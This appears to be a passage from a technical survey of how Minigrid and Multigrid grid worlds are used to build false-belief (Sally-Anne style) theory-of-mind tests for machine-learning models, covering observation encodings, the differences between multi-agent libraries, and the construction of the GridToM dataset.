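# Minigrid and Multigrid in machine theory-of-mind research: what simple 2D grid worlds can and cannot show

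## Theory-of-mind tests and the case for small worlds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, percepts and other mental states to an agent and to predict its behaviour from them. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s, and computer scientists now test for it in machine-learning systems. Many of the machine tests use a grid world, a simulated world of square tiles in which agents act in discrete time steps. Minigrid is a widely used software library for building such worlds, and several extensions called Multigrid add more agents. A typical scene has a few rooms, doors, a ball or a key, and two agents that cannot always see what the other is doing.

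The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, and because inferring them helps predict what others will do. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, but they also noted that she might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Later tests face the same difficulty, because a right answer is good evidence of mental-state inference only if the subject could not easily have reached it another way.

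### The Sally-Anne test

The best-known theory-of-mind test checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. Wimmer and Perner introduced the original puppet play in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used it to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. In the standard version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

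The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that to reach it, the child must consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. The test works only if that belief is false, because if Sally knew where the marble was, the child could predict where she would look from its actual position, without considering her mind. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the start. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes these reality and memory questions as a check that a correct answer about Sally was not due to chance.

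The true-belief control is a matched version of the task in which Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so she will look in the box. The control identifies a subject who has only learned to name the first container in the story, because that subject gets every false-belief task right and every control wrong. A subject who always names the marble's present location gets the opposite results. To get both versions right, the subject's answer has to vary with what Sally saw, or at least with something in the scene that correlates with it.

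The control does not rule out that a false-belief task may be hard for reasons unconnected with minds, e.g., because the child must remember an old location while knowing the new one. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a test for this that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, Anne moves the ball, and the child predicts where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the way that Sally's belief is, but predicting what it shows doesn't require reasoning about a mind. If a child fails this task too, the failure on the false-belief task may have little to do with theory of mind. A test's extraneous load is everything it demands apart from inferring a mental state, and much of the argument for grid worlds concerns reducing that load.

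Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief because it is about the world. A second-order belief is about another agent's belief. In a test for second-order belief, Sally peeps through the window and sees the move without Anne noticing. Sally now knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. The experimenter asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, even though Sally will look in the box. Beliefs can be nested further, though Premack and Woodruff estimated that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

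### What each agent can see, in symbols

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minigrid environment as a rectangle of tiles, each of which is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. An agent can turn, move forward, pick up or drop an object, or operate something such as a door. By default, the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent may see the whole grid or only up to a fixed distance. When an agent receives only part of the world's state, researchers call this partial observability.

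The usual mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, divide its parts between the world and the agents. The world consists of

- a set of states *S*, where one state is a complete description of the grid at one moment, including the position of every object and agent;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state from the present state and the action taken.

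Everything else belongs to the agent. Agent *i* has an observation function ω*ᵢ*, which returns the part of state *s* that the agent sees, ω*ᵢ*(*s*). It also has a reward function, which represents what it wants, a discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count than early ones, and a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use the more common formulation, which treats observation and reward as parts of the environment. Giving each agent its own observation function allows two agents to see different things in the same world, which a false-belief test requires. The 2018 experiments had only one acting agent in each world, but Rabinowitz and colleagues remark that the extension to several is simple.

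The Sally-Anne test fits this scheme with one added rule. When Sally sees someone put the marble somewhere, she comes to believe it is there; otherwise her belief does not change.

| Event | Marble's actual place | Sally's belief if she leaves | Sally's belief if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves, or stays | basket | basket | basket |
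| Anne moves the marble | box | basket | box |
| Sally searches | box | looks in the basket | looks in the box |

*UserHarness* (2026) applies the same distinctions to ToMi, a collection of computer-generated false-belief stories, and shows that each kind of question is about a different quantity. A reality question is about the state, a memory question is about an earlier belief or observation, and a belief question is about the present belief. A question about where someone will search is about an action, which, as Leslie pointed out, follows from the person's goal and belief together.

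A belief of this kind is a stipulated belief: the experimenter's rule assigns it to the simulated agent, and it then serves as the correct answer. The rule is a simplification. In the full model an agent holds a probability *b*(*s*) for every possible state and revises it after each action *a* and observation *o* by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′) × Σ*ₛ* P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum gives the probability that the world has moved into state *s*′, and the factor in front of it removes the states that do not fit what the agent has just seen. If Sally knew Anne's habits, she would put some probability on the box. In the table, she assigns zero probability to anything moving while she isn't looking, and most versions of the test assume this.

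The subject of the test usually has more information than Sally and must keep its own knowledge separate from hers. Rabinowitz and colleagues, for example, gave their observer a view of the whole grid, including what individual agents cannot see.

### Why researchers choose grids

Rabinowitz and colleagues briefly justify working in grids by citing "their simplicity and ease of control", and add that their constructions "should generalise to richer domains too". The 2018 study did not test this expectation, because all of its experiments took place in grids. Later researchers give more specific reasons for using grids.

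A false-belief test depends above all on controlling what each character sees. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example from MMToM-QA, an earlier dataset of videos of everyday tasks, in which nobody can tell from the video alone whether the main character really saw a plate. If the experimenter does not know what the character saw, they cannot know what the character believes, and the question has no secure answer. In GridToM, the grid dataset that Li and colleagues built, a closed door blocks all perception of what lies beyond it, and the data include what each agent could perceive at every stage.

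Small worlds also permit exact computation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent in Minigrid and used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes to the goal, so they could mark every step as optimal or not. They studied one agent pursuing a goal and did not test theory of mind. They also made the whole grid visible to the agent, partly to avoid having to account for memory and belief updating under uncertainty. A theory-of-mind test needs some partial observability, but it can restrict what the agents in the scene see while showing the whole grid to the model being tested.

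The 2018 study includes a case of inference about other agents that is simple enough to work out by hand. Some of its simulated agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five moves (up, down, left, right and stay). Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameter α controls how uneven the probabilities tend to be. By Bayes' rule, after an observer has seen an agent make one move, the chance that its next move will be the same is (α + 1)/(5α + 1). When α = 0.01, most agents nearly always repeat a favourite move, and the chance is 0.96. When α = 3, it is 0.25, only slightly higher than the 0.2 expected from a random guess. Rabinowitz and colleagues could therefore compare their trained observer with an optimal one, which is rarely possible with film of real people.

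Grid worlds are easy to vary and quick to run. Rabinowitz and colleagues generated new worlds by sampling the positions of walls, objects and agents at random. *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (2023), a benchmark of household tasks built on Minigrid, runs at about 600 frames per second on an ordinary laptop. GridToM combines 27 maps, two sets of starting positions, two orientations, six orders of movement, and a true-belief and a false-belief version of each story to make 1,296 samples. That count somewhat overstates the dataset's variety, since all the samples share 27 floor plans and essentially one plot. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* that randomising the layout, the states and the agents' movements at scale helps to break the accidental regularities that a model could exploit, although they caution that careless grid designs still contain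 some.

Ma and colleagues give a further reason, specific to language models. These models' training text, gathered from across the internet, probably includes research papers that describe the Sally-Anne test, and many earlier studies tested them with the original wording or something close to it. A correct answer might therefore reflect recall. In a simulator, researchers can construct scenes that are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but a new scene can still have a familiar plot. The belief task of Ma and colleagues repeats the Sally-Anne story, with an agent called Green moving a ball while an agent called Red is shut in a side room, so a model trained on that story may still answer from recall.

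### From food trucks to language models

The use of small maps in this field predates Minigrid. In studies published in 2011 and 2017, Chris Baker and colleagues showed people a bird's-eye view of an agent walking across a campus to buy lunch from one of several food trucks. The trucks could park in two places, and the agent could not see the whole campus at once. Mao and colleagues describe the task: from a single path, the observer had to infer how much the agent wanted each truck and where the agent believed the trucks to be. An agent who walks past one truck, looks round a corner and then turns back was presumably hoping for something better. Baker and colleagues modelled the walker as a rational planner under partial observability and reasoned backwards with Bayes' rule:

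P(belief, desire | path) ∝ P(path | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The researchers wanted to explain human judgement, and they wrote the model of the walker by hand. Rabinowitz and colleagues took direct inspiration from these experiments in 2018 but replaced the hand-written model with ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict how agents behave by observing many of them. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) objected that nobody had compared ToMnet's results with those of human observers. They built a model observer based on a psychological theory of how people use remembered experience to make decisions, and reported that its predictions on 11 × 11 grids agreed well with those of human participants.

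The purpose of the grid changed with large language models. ToMnet had learned about agents inside grid worlds, so a test in a new grid resembled its training. A language model has already been trained on other material, so the grid tests it in an unfamiliar setting. Ma and colleagues turned Minigrid episodes into text and asked GPT-4 and its predecessor questions about them, in what they called a proof of concept with 100 instances per task. Li and colleagues followed with multimodal models (language models that also take images or video as input) and showed them the scenes as video with accompanying text.

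The older line of work also continues. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model converts a verbal description into settings for a model of a rational agent, including the size of the grid and any barrier that blocks the agent's view. *MindZero* (2026) still uses a grid world to pose questions about goals, such as which two coloured blocks a person means to bring together. Other researchers have moved to richer scenes. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets 300 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional household, where agents have to act on what others know as well as answer questions about it. On the hard tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about beliefs and scored 0.0% on completing the tasks consistently.

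Whether grids are still worth using alongside such simulated households depends on what they can express and whether their simplicity isolates mental-state inference. Doors and limited views suit beliefs about where a ball is, but it is less obvious how coloured tiles could represent an emotion or a deception. Li and colleagues hold that a grid's simplicity reduces the other demands on a model enough for it to focus on the theory-of-mind task, and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim. But a bare scene with fewer distractions may equally make it easier for a model to solve the task without inferring mental states.

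## How Minigrid and Multigrid represent a world with several agents

Minigrid began as a tool for graduate students at Mila, an artificial-intelligence institute in Quebec. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues explain that its developers put customisability and simplicity first, and used few outside packages so that users could understand and change the whole program. A basic environment needs only a few instructions, which make an empty grid, surround it with walls, and place a goal and the agent. A task in which the agent must go to a named object took 26 lines of code. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, has also taken over the tasks of BabyAI, an offshoot in which agents follow instructions in ordinary language.

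Minigrid has a single agent. The multi-agent libraries copy its tiles, views and actions with small changes, some of which affect what one agent can learn about another by looking.

### Three numbers for every tile

The *API Reference* for a personal copy of Minigrid lists eight built-in kinds of object: wall, floor, door, key, ball, box, goal and lava. An agent can pick up keys, balls and boxes, and it can walk onto floor, goals, lava and open doors. It must be carrying a key of the same colour to unlock a door. A standard box can contain another object, but the box disappears when an agent opens it, leaving the contents on its tile. This makes it a poor substitute for Sally's basket.

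The agent receives each tile as three whole numbers, for the type of object, its colour and its state. The eleven type codes include codes for an agent, an empty tile and an unseen tile. According to the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, the official page for one standard maze, the state number refers to doors: 0 means open, 1 closed and 2 locked. Other objects normally have state 0, so a grey wall is (2, 5, 0). A box has state 0 whether it is full or empty, so an agent can't tell which by looking.

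By default the agent receives a square of 7 × 7 tiles, encoded as 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. The agent stands in the middle of the square's near edge, so it sees up to six tiles ahead, three to either side and nothing behind. When the agent turns, the square turns with it. The agent also receives its direction (0 for right, 1 for down, 2 for left, 3 for up) and a mission, a short text such as "reach the goal".

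Rooms built with the library's room-building tool are 7 tiles wide by default, counting their walls, with 5 × 5 tiles of floor inside. Neighbouring rooms share a wall, so a row of three is 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 tiles wide. An agent in the middle of the floor sees as far as the walls in front and to the sides but doesn't see the two rows of floor behind it. An experimenter who assumes that every agent in a room sees everything in it will sometimes assign an agent the wrong belief.

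### One time step

An episode starts with a fresh grid and a first observation. Each time step then has the same four stages.

1. The agent chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle or done.
2. The program applies the action to the grid.
3. The program works out the reward and checks whether the episode is over.
4. The agent receives its new observation.

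Turning left or right takes a full time step. Picking up, dropping and toggling all act on the tile directly in front of the agent, which opens or closes a door by toggling it. An action that is impossible in the current state, such as picking up when there is nothing to pick up, has no effect. The agent uses the "done" action, which involves no movement, to declare the task complete.

Actions are deterministic unless the experimenter adds noise. Minigrid provides optional changes as wrappers, which are pieces of code that alter what goes into or comes out of an environment. One wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* carries out the intended action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the first six actions at random. Because the random pick can also be the intended action, a turn or a move succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1/6, or about 0.917. Anyone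 inferring such an agent's goal from its path has to allow for occasional random actions.

Reward is zero until the agent succeeds. In the Four Rooms maze, success then earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 gets a reward of 0.82, and one that reaches it at step 100 gets 0.1. An agent that runs out of time gets zero. In mazes with lava, stepping into it also gives zero and ends the episode. Because shorter routes earn higher rewards, a well-trained agent tends to head straight for its goal, which makes the goal easier to infer from the first few moves.

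### What blocks an agent's view

Before sending an observation, the program computes a visibility mask, which marks each tile in the agent's square as true or false. A property of each object determines whether an agent can see past it. According to the *API Reference*, walls and closed doors block sight, while open doors do not. Objects let sight through by default, so an agent can see past balls, keys and boxes. The agent can still see the wall or closed door that blocks its view. Tiles marked false get the code for "unseen", whatever they hold.

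Two settings change what the agent can see. One lets it see through walls and is off by default. The other sets the width of its square field of view, which must be an odd number of at least 3.

The researcher can also read the mask. One function returns the full mask, and another checks whether the agent sees the object at a given position. The researcher can therefore base a stipulated belief on the program's record of what the agent saw, rather than judging it from a picture.

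Suppose an agent stands directly in front of an open green door in a wall that spans its whole view. Beyond the door are a red ball and, at the far end, a grey wall. The agent then toggles the door closed.

| Tiles ahead | What is there | Seen with the door open | Seen with the door closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green door | door, green, 0 | door, green, 1 |
| 2 | nothing | empty | unseen |
| 3 | red ball | ball, red, 0 | unseen |
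| 4 | nothing | empty | unseen |
| 5 | nothing | empty | unseen |
| 6 | grey wall | wall, grey, 0 | unseen |

Closing the door changed only one number in the world, the door's state, which went from 0 to 1. But the agent can no longer see the 5 × 7 = 35 tiles of its square view that lie beyond the door.

If someone now moves the ball from the third tile to the fifth, the agent's observation stays the same. In the notation for observation functions, ω(*s*) = ω(*s*′), where *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after the move. The observation also doesn't record where the ball used to be, so an agent that chooses its actions from the current observation alone cannot act on the ball's old position. kandouss gives an example without a door in *Multi-agent gridworlds*. An agent sees the goal and has to turn left to start moving towards it, but after the turn the goal is out of view, and without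 memory the agent is unlikely to continue. Minigrid supplies observations, but a belief about the ball has to come from either a trained agent's memory or the experimenter's rule.

### Full views and pictures

Another of the Farama Foundation's wrappers replaces the agent's square view with the whole grid. In a maze of 11 × 11 tiles, the observation grows from 147 numbers to 363. The wrapper ignores the visibility mask, so closed doors hide nothing. The array therefore gives an omniscient view, which includes what individual agents cannot see. The wrapper also writes the agent into its tile, with the agent's direction as the third number. A third number of 1 means "closed" on a door's tile and "facing down" on an agent's. The agent's numbers replace whatever the tile held, so when an agent stands in an open doorway, the door disappears from the array.

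A false-belief test usually needs this wider view, because a subject that receives only Sally's view can't tell that the marble has moved, so it can't recognise her belief as false.

Pixel wrappers turn either view into a colour image, with 8 × 8 pixels per tile by default, so the agent's own view becomes an image of 56 × 56 pixels. In the image of the whole grid, the program by default highlights the tiles the agent can see. This helps researchers understand what a trained agent is doing, but in a theory-of-mind test it reveals part of the answer, because the subject can read the agent's field of view from the image instead of having to work it out from the walls and doors. Experimenters can turn the highlighting off, and a careful description of a test would mention whether they did.

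### Libraries with nearly the same name

At least three separate libraries extend Minigrid to several agents, and papers do not always make clear which one they used.

The first is gym-multigrid, which Fickinger released with two games (*Multi-Agent Gridworld Environment (MultiGrid)*, 2020). In one, agents score by dropping a ball in a goal, and they can pass the ball to one another or take it from an opponent. In the other, they collect balls of their own colour. The second is MarlGrid, by kandouss. Its agents see different parts of a shared grid, act independently and receive separate rewards. According to *MarlGrid*, EnvPool's documentation for a reimplementation, Ndousse and coauthors used the library's GoalCycle environments in a 2021 paper on social learning.

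The third is Ini Oguntola's MultiGrid, which users install as "multigrid". Its interface is close to Minigrid's, and according to its documentation, it runs simulations 10 to 20 times faster than Minigrid in the developers' own benchmarks. The documentation of marl-minigrid, a library that closely resembles MarlGrid, also describes a class called MultiGrid, so the name alone doesn't identify the software used in an experiment.

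The citation can also mislead readers. Oguntola's documentation asks users to cite Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but that paper does not describe the library. It proposes rewarding agents for predicting one another's beliefs, and its one experiment takes place in ParticleWorld, a flat world in which agents move among landmarks. Each agent receives a list of relative positions, and rewards depend on straight-line distance to a target. The paper uses whether a door is locked as an example of a belief to represent, but the experiment has no doors. A later study that cites the paper for its software follows the developers' request, but the citation is not evidence that agents in MultiGrid learn anything about each other's beliefs.

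### Who acts first

With *k* agents, the next state depends on what all of them do:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*¹ₜ, *a*²ₜ, …, *a*ᵏₜ)

As kandouss points out, for any one agent, the other agents' choices are like a hidden part of the state, as long as those agents follow fixed policies. If they are still learning, the world's rules appear to change over time, which makes training harder.

The formula treats the actions as simultaneous, but a program has to apply them one after another. If Sally and Anne both try to pick up a ball that lies between them, whoever acts first gets it and the other's action has no effect. According to *mosaic_multigrid*, a maintained offshoot of gym-multigrid, the original shuffled the order of the agents at every step using random numbers that the experimenter's seed did not control, so two runs with the same seed and the same actions could end differently. The offshoot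 still shuffles the agents but ties the order to the seed. Random order is also the default in *Creating New Env in Multigrid*, a guide to a different codebase also named gym_multigrid.

So a step with two competing agents can have two outcomes, even though each single action is deterministic. This is a problem for a staged false-belief scene, because the same script may produce two different stories. The simplest remedy is to let only one agent change anything in each step while the others wait. Gym-multigrid has an action for standing still. Minigrid and Oguntola's MultiGrid do not, so a waiting agent there must choose an action that happens to have no effect. Turning on the spot doesn't work, because it changes what the agent sees.

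Libraries also differ on whether two agents may stand on the same tile. MarlGrid does not allow it, according to kandouss, while the documentation of marl-minigrid lists a "ghost mode" that does allow it. If agents cannot share a tile, one can keep another out of a room by standing in the doorway, but with ghost mode on, the second agent can walk through the first.

### How one agent appears in another's view

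In Oguntola's MultiGrid, an agent appears in another agent's view as three numbers: a code marking it as an agent, its colour and the direction it is facing. The program also records what each agent is carrying, but stores this outside those three numbers. It draws each agent only as a coloured triangle pointing in the direction the agent is facing.

In a scene modelled on the Sally-Anne test, this means that when Anne picks up a ball, the ball leaves its tile and no number in Sally's view shows that Anne has it. Sally can know where the ball is only if she saw it disappear from the tile in front of Anne and remembers that. The same is true of a model that receives only these numbers. A question meant to test whether the model tracks Sally's belief therefore also tests whether it can follow an object that has vanished from the scene, which adds to the test's extraneous load.

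Gym-multigrid avoids the problem by using six numbers per tile. Fickinger lists them as the type and colour of the object or agent, the type and colour of whatever the agent is carrying, the agent's direction, and a marker for whether the agent on the tile is the one observing. The marker is useful in the full view, where an agent cannot recognise itself by a fixed position.

*mosaic_multigrid* went back to three numbers per cell, and at first its agents could not see who had the ball. This made defending almost impossible for an agent without memory. The fix was to add 100 to an agent's direction when it holds a ball, so 1 means "facing down" and 101 means "facing down with a ball". This is enough for soccer, where every carried object is a ball, but an observer could not tell from it whether the ball was red or blue.

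| | gym-multigrid | MarlGrid | Oguntola's MultiGrid | mosaic_multigrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view | 3 × 3 tiles, 6 numbers each | colour image | 7 × 7 tiles, 3 numbers each | 3 × 3 tiles, 3 numbers each |
| Another agent's direction | visible | visible | visible | visible |
| What it is carrying | type and colour | no entry in EnvPool's numerical format | no entry | only whether it has a ball |
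| Main tasks | soccer, collecting balls | reaching goals in empty or cluttered grids | exploration | soccer, basketball, American football, collecting balls |

In EnvPool's numerical format for MarlGrid, directions in an agent's partial view are relative to that agent, while directions in the full view are relative to the map. If Sally and Anne both face east, Anne appears to face up in Sally's partial view, because that view is drawn with Sally's line of sight pointing up. A model that receives both kinds of array without an explanation could easily misread where someone is looking.

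MarlGrid also has an optional setting, with no counterpart in the other libraries, that changes an agent's colour according to its record. Rewards shift the colour from red towards blue, a penalty turns it red again, and the effect of past rewards fades by 5% per step. An onlooker can therefore pick out a successful agent without having watched it succeed. That is the purpose in research on learning from others, but an observer that follows blue agents may have learned only a rule about colour, and nothing about what those agents know.

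### Versions and speed in 2026

Gym-multigrid depends on OpenAI's Gym, which is no longer maintained, and most current work uses its successor, Gymnasium. *mosaic_multigrid* moved the games to Gymnasium, and its version 6.5.0 has 50 registered environments. Its developers list the errors they corrected. In soccer, for example, the ball vanished permanently after the first goal, and the episode ran to its 10,000-step limit. Results from older versions of these games may partly reflect such errors.

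EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, reimplements the 81 Minigrid and 96 BabyAI environments of Minigrid 3.0.0 and returns observations in the standard three-number code. It also reimplements one particular revision of MarlGrid. According to its documentation, one MarlGrid task has "15x15" in its name but a grid size of 11, and EnvPool keeps the name to match the original.

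Oguntola's speedup of 10 to 20 times over Minigrid is for whole environments, while the *mosaic_multigrid* developers report a speedup of 10 to 100 times for generating observations alone, so the two figures do not show which library is faster. Speed matters a great deal to researchers who train agents over millions of steps, but much less in a test like GridToM, where a large model answers questions about prepared scenes and running the model takes most of the time.

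### Sight, gaze and messages

In all these libraries, each tile is either visible to an agent or not. If a tile is visible, the agent receives its exact contents, whether it is one tile away or six. An agent can't merely glimpse an object, mistake a key for a ball in poor light, or overlook something in plain view. This makes it easier to set a correct answer, because the experimenter never has to decide whether Sally was paying attention. But an agent is never uncertain about a visible object unless someone adds that uncertainty.

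An agent always looks in the direction its body faces, because it has no head or eyes to turn separately. Turning to look elsewhere takes a time step, and any agent watching can see the turn. An observer who knows another agent's position, direction and view settings can work out exactly which tiles that agent sees.

The observer may not know the settings, though. In Oguntola's MultiGrid, each agent has its own view size and its own permission to see through walls, but the three numbers that other agents receive about it include neither. marl-minigrid also lets the experimenter hide chosen types of object from a particular agent. Two agents can then stand side by side, face the same way and look the same apart from colour, while only one of them sees the ball. To predict what either agent will do, an observer would have to infer what it can see from its behaviour. The library's documentation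 lists a function for checking whether an agent sees a given tile but marks it as not implemented, so an experimenter would have to work this out from the agent's observation.

None of the standard actions lets an agent point, speak or send a message, so a researcher who wants communication has to add it. For team games, *mosaic_multigrid* adds something close to communication, because a 3 × 3 view covers only 7 to 9% of the field and teammates almost never see each other. In the team versions, each agent receives the relative position and direction of every teammate and whether that teammate has the ball, even when the teammate is out of sight. This makes passing and coverage easier to learn, but it also means that an agent always knows where its teammates are, and a theory-of-mind test may need it not to know. Without such additions, one agent can inform another only by changing something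 that the other will see, for example by opening a door or moving a ball into its view.

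## Building a false-belief test from rooms and doors

A false-belief test requires an agent that learns where something is and then misses a change. In a grid world, the simplest way to make an agent miss a change is to block its view with a closed door. Ma and colleagues used this method to build a close copy of the Sally-Anne test in Minigrid. Their map has a main room on the left and three small rooms on the right. An agent called Red plays Sally, and one called Green plays Anne.

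1. Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches. The room takes the place of Sally's basket.
2. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, as Sally left the room.
3. Green carries the ball from Room 2 to Room 3, as Anne moved the marble to the box.
4. The experimenter asks what Red believes.

The language model being tested reads the episode as text, which includes a list of objects with their coordinates, a map drawn in letters, and every action with the agent's new position and direction. Ma and colleagues then show it two more letter maps, one with the ball in Room 2 and one with the ball in Room 3, and ask which Red is more likely to believe. Unlike the answer to where Sally will look, the answer here does not depend on whether the agent wants the ball.

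Earlier grid versions of the Sally-Anne test had no agent in Anne's role. As Mao and colleagues describe them, the program moved the target during the episode, and the observer had to predict whether the agent would go to the target's old location or its new one. This setup can test first-order belief, but testing second-order belief requires another agent that holds a belief about the first agent's belief.

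### The belief rule

The rule that fixes Sally's belief also fixes Red's, and it can be written as a formula. Let *x*(*t*) be the ball's actual place at time *t*, and let *Bᵢ*(*t*) be the place where agent *i* believes it to be. Then

*Bᵢ*(*t*) = *x*(*t*), if agent *i* sees the ball at time *t*

*Bᵢ*(*t*) = *Bᵢ*(*t* − 1), otherwise

The experimenter can apply the rule with only the ball's true location at each step and a record of who saw it. Red last saw the ball in Room 2, so Red's belief stays at Room 2 while the door is shut. If Red leaves the door open and sees the ball arrive in Room 3, Red's belief becomes Room 3, the answer in the true-belief control.

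The rule fails if Sally comes back, looks into the basket and finds it empty. She doesn't see the marble, so by the rule she still believes it is in the basket. Bayes' rule doesn't fix this if she gives zero probability to the marble moving while she was away, because the empty basket then contradicts every state she thought possible and the formula comes to 0/0.

An experimenter who asks about Sally's belief before she searches doesn't need to specify what she believes after finding the object gone. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had to specify this in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* because their simulated agents do search. Each agent keeps its belief about an object's position until it sees that the object is no longer there. It then guesses another position in the room and walks there to check.

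### Beliefs about beliefs

For a second-order belief, agent *i* also has to judge what agent *j* sees. Let *Bᵢⱼ*(*t*) be the place where *i* thinks *j* believes the ball to be. Then

*Bᵢⱼ*(*t*) = *Bᵢ*(*t*), if *i* judges at time *t* that *j* sees the ball

*Bᵢⱼ*(*t*) = *Bᵢⱼ*(*t* − 1), otherwise

This judgement can be wrong, so *i* can be mistaken about *j*'s belief even when *i* knows where the ball is. Ma and colleagues add two steps to their story to create such a mistake.

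| Time | Event | Ball's actual place | Red's belief | Green's belief about Red's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green puts the ball in Room 2 while Red watches | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| 2 | Red enters Room 1 and shuts the door | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| 3 | Green moves the ball to Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| 4 | Green enters Room 2 and shuts the door | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
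| 5 | Red leaves Room 1, goes to Room 3 and sees the ball | Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 2 |

At time 3, Red is wrong about where the ball is, and Green is right about what Red believes. At time 5, Red has found the ball, but Green doesn't know this because it is behind a closed door.

The rule does not explain why Red walks to Room 3. An agent that wanted the ball and believed it was in Room 2 would have tried Room 2 first. An observer who reasoned backwards from Red's path, as in the food-truck experiments, might conclude that Red had already known where the ball was. Ma and colleagues used rule-based planners to move their agents through set scenarios, so the scenario determines where Red goes.

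### Making GridToM's 1,296 scenes

GridToM, by Li and colleagues, removes the ball and has one agent keep track of the other. Its printed example has a white agent, a yellow agent and three coloured rooms off a corridor. White walks into the red room and closes the door while yellow watches from the corridor. Yellow then goes into the green room, closing the door in the false-belief version and leaving it open in the true-belief control. White then leaves the red room, goes into the purple room and closes the door, and the video ends.

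With *x*(*t*) as white's position, the belief rule gives the answer for each version. If yellow closes its door, it still believes that white is in the red room. If yellow leaves the door open, it sees white go into the purple room and believes that white is there. The two versions match more closely than those of the original test, in which Sally leaves the room in one and stays in the other. Here yellow goes to the same place both times, and the only difference is whether yellow closes the door.

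Li and colleagues drew the 27 maps by hand in Excel, each 10 tiles by 7 with three rooms. They used Python scripts to check that walls enclosed every room and that the doors were in valid places, then rendered the maps with Oguntola's MultiGrid. Every scene uses colours from a palette of six, and the agents' colours differ from those of the rooms. The agents start in the corridors, facing in random directions. Their paths come from breadth-first search, which finds shortest routes. Each video has about 40 frames of 294 × 420 pixels, or 42 × 42 pixels per tile.

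The number of scenes is

27 maps × 2 starting positions × 2 orientations × 6 orders of movement × 2 belief conditions = 1,296

There are six orders because three rooms can be assigned to three roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The roles are white's first stop, yellow's destination, and white's final room. There are 648 basic scenes, and each appears in two belief conditions, one with yellow's door closed and one with it open.

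After generating the scenes, Li and colleagues used scripts to verify the layout, paths, doors and type of task. The scripts divide each episode into three stages with fixed timing to control the order of events. People then reviewed samples for faulty layouts, illogical movements and incoherent stories. These checks would catch an agent that walked into a dead end or a caption that did not fit the video. None of the listed checks compares what the captions claim an agent can see with the visibility mask that the software computes.

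### What the questions ask

GridToM has three types of question. The "initial belief" questions are about the scene, despite their name. There are three for each of the 648 basic scenes: how many agents there are and what colours they are, which room the white agent walked into, and which room the yellow agent walked into. These questions total 1,944.

The three check questions partly serve the purpose of the reality and memory questions in the Sally-Anne test. The question about white covers the opening frames, so the answer is white's first room, and none of the three covers where white is at the end. A model that missed white's last move would pass these checks and also get the false-belief question right, because it would still place white in the red room. The true-belief control is needed to detect that error.

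The first-order question is which room yellow believes white "should be in" at the end of the video. The second-order question is which room white believes yellow thinks white is in. The answer choices for both are the two rooms white has visited, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

Each scene has three versions of the video. One shows the whole map, and the other two show white's and yellow's views, in which Li and colleagues mask whatever lies beyond a door that the agent has closed. In the main test, the models receive the whole-map video and have to work out what each agent missed. Li and colleagues use the agents' views mainly in experiments on what happens inside the models.

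In the true-belief scenes, Li and colleagues treat yellow's view as equivalent to the omniscient one. This overstates what yellow sees, since white spends part of the episode behind the closed red door, but it doesn't affect the answer because yellow still sees white go into the purple room.

### A door that moves at the same instant

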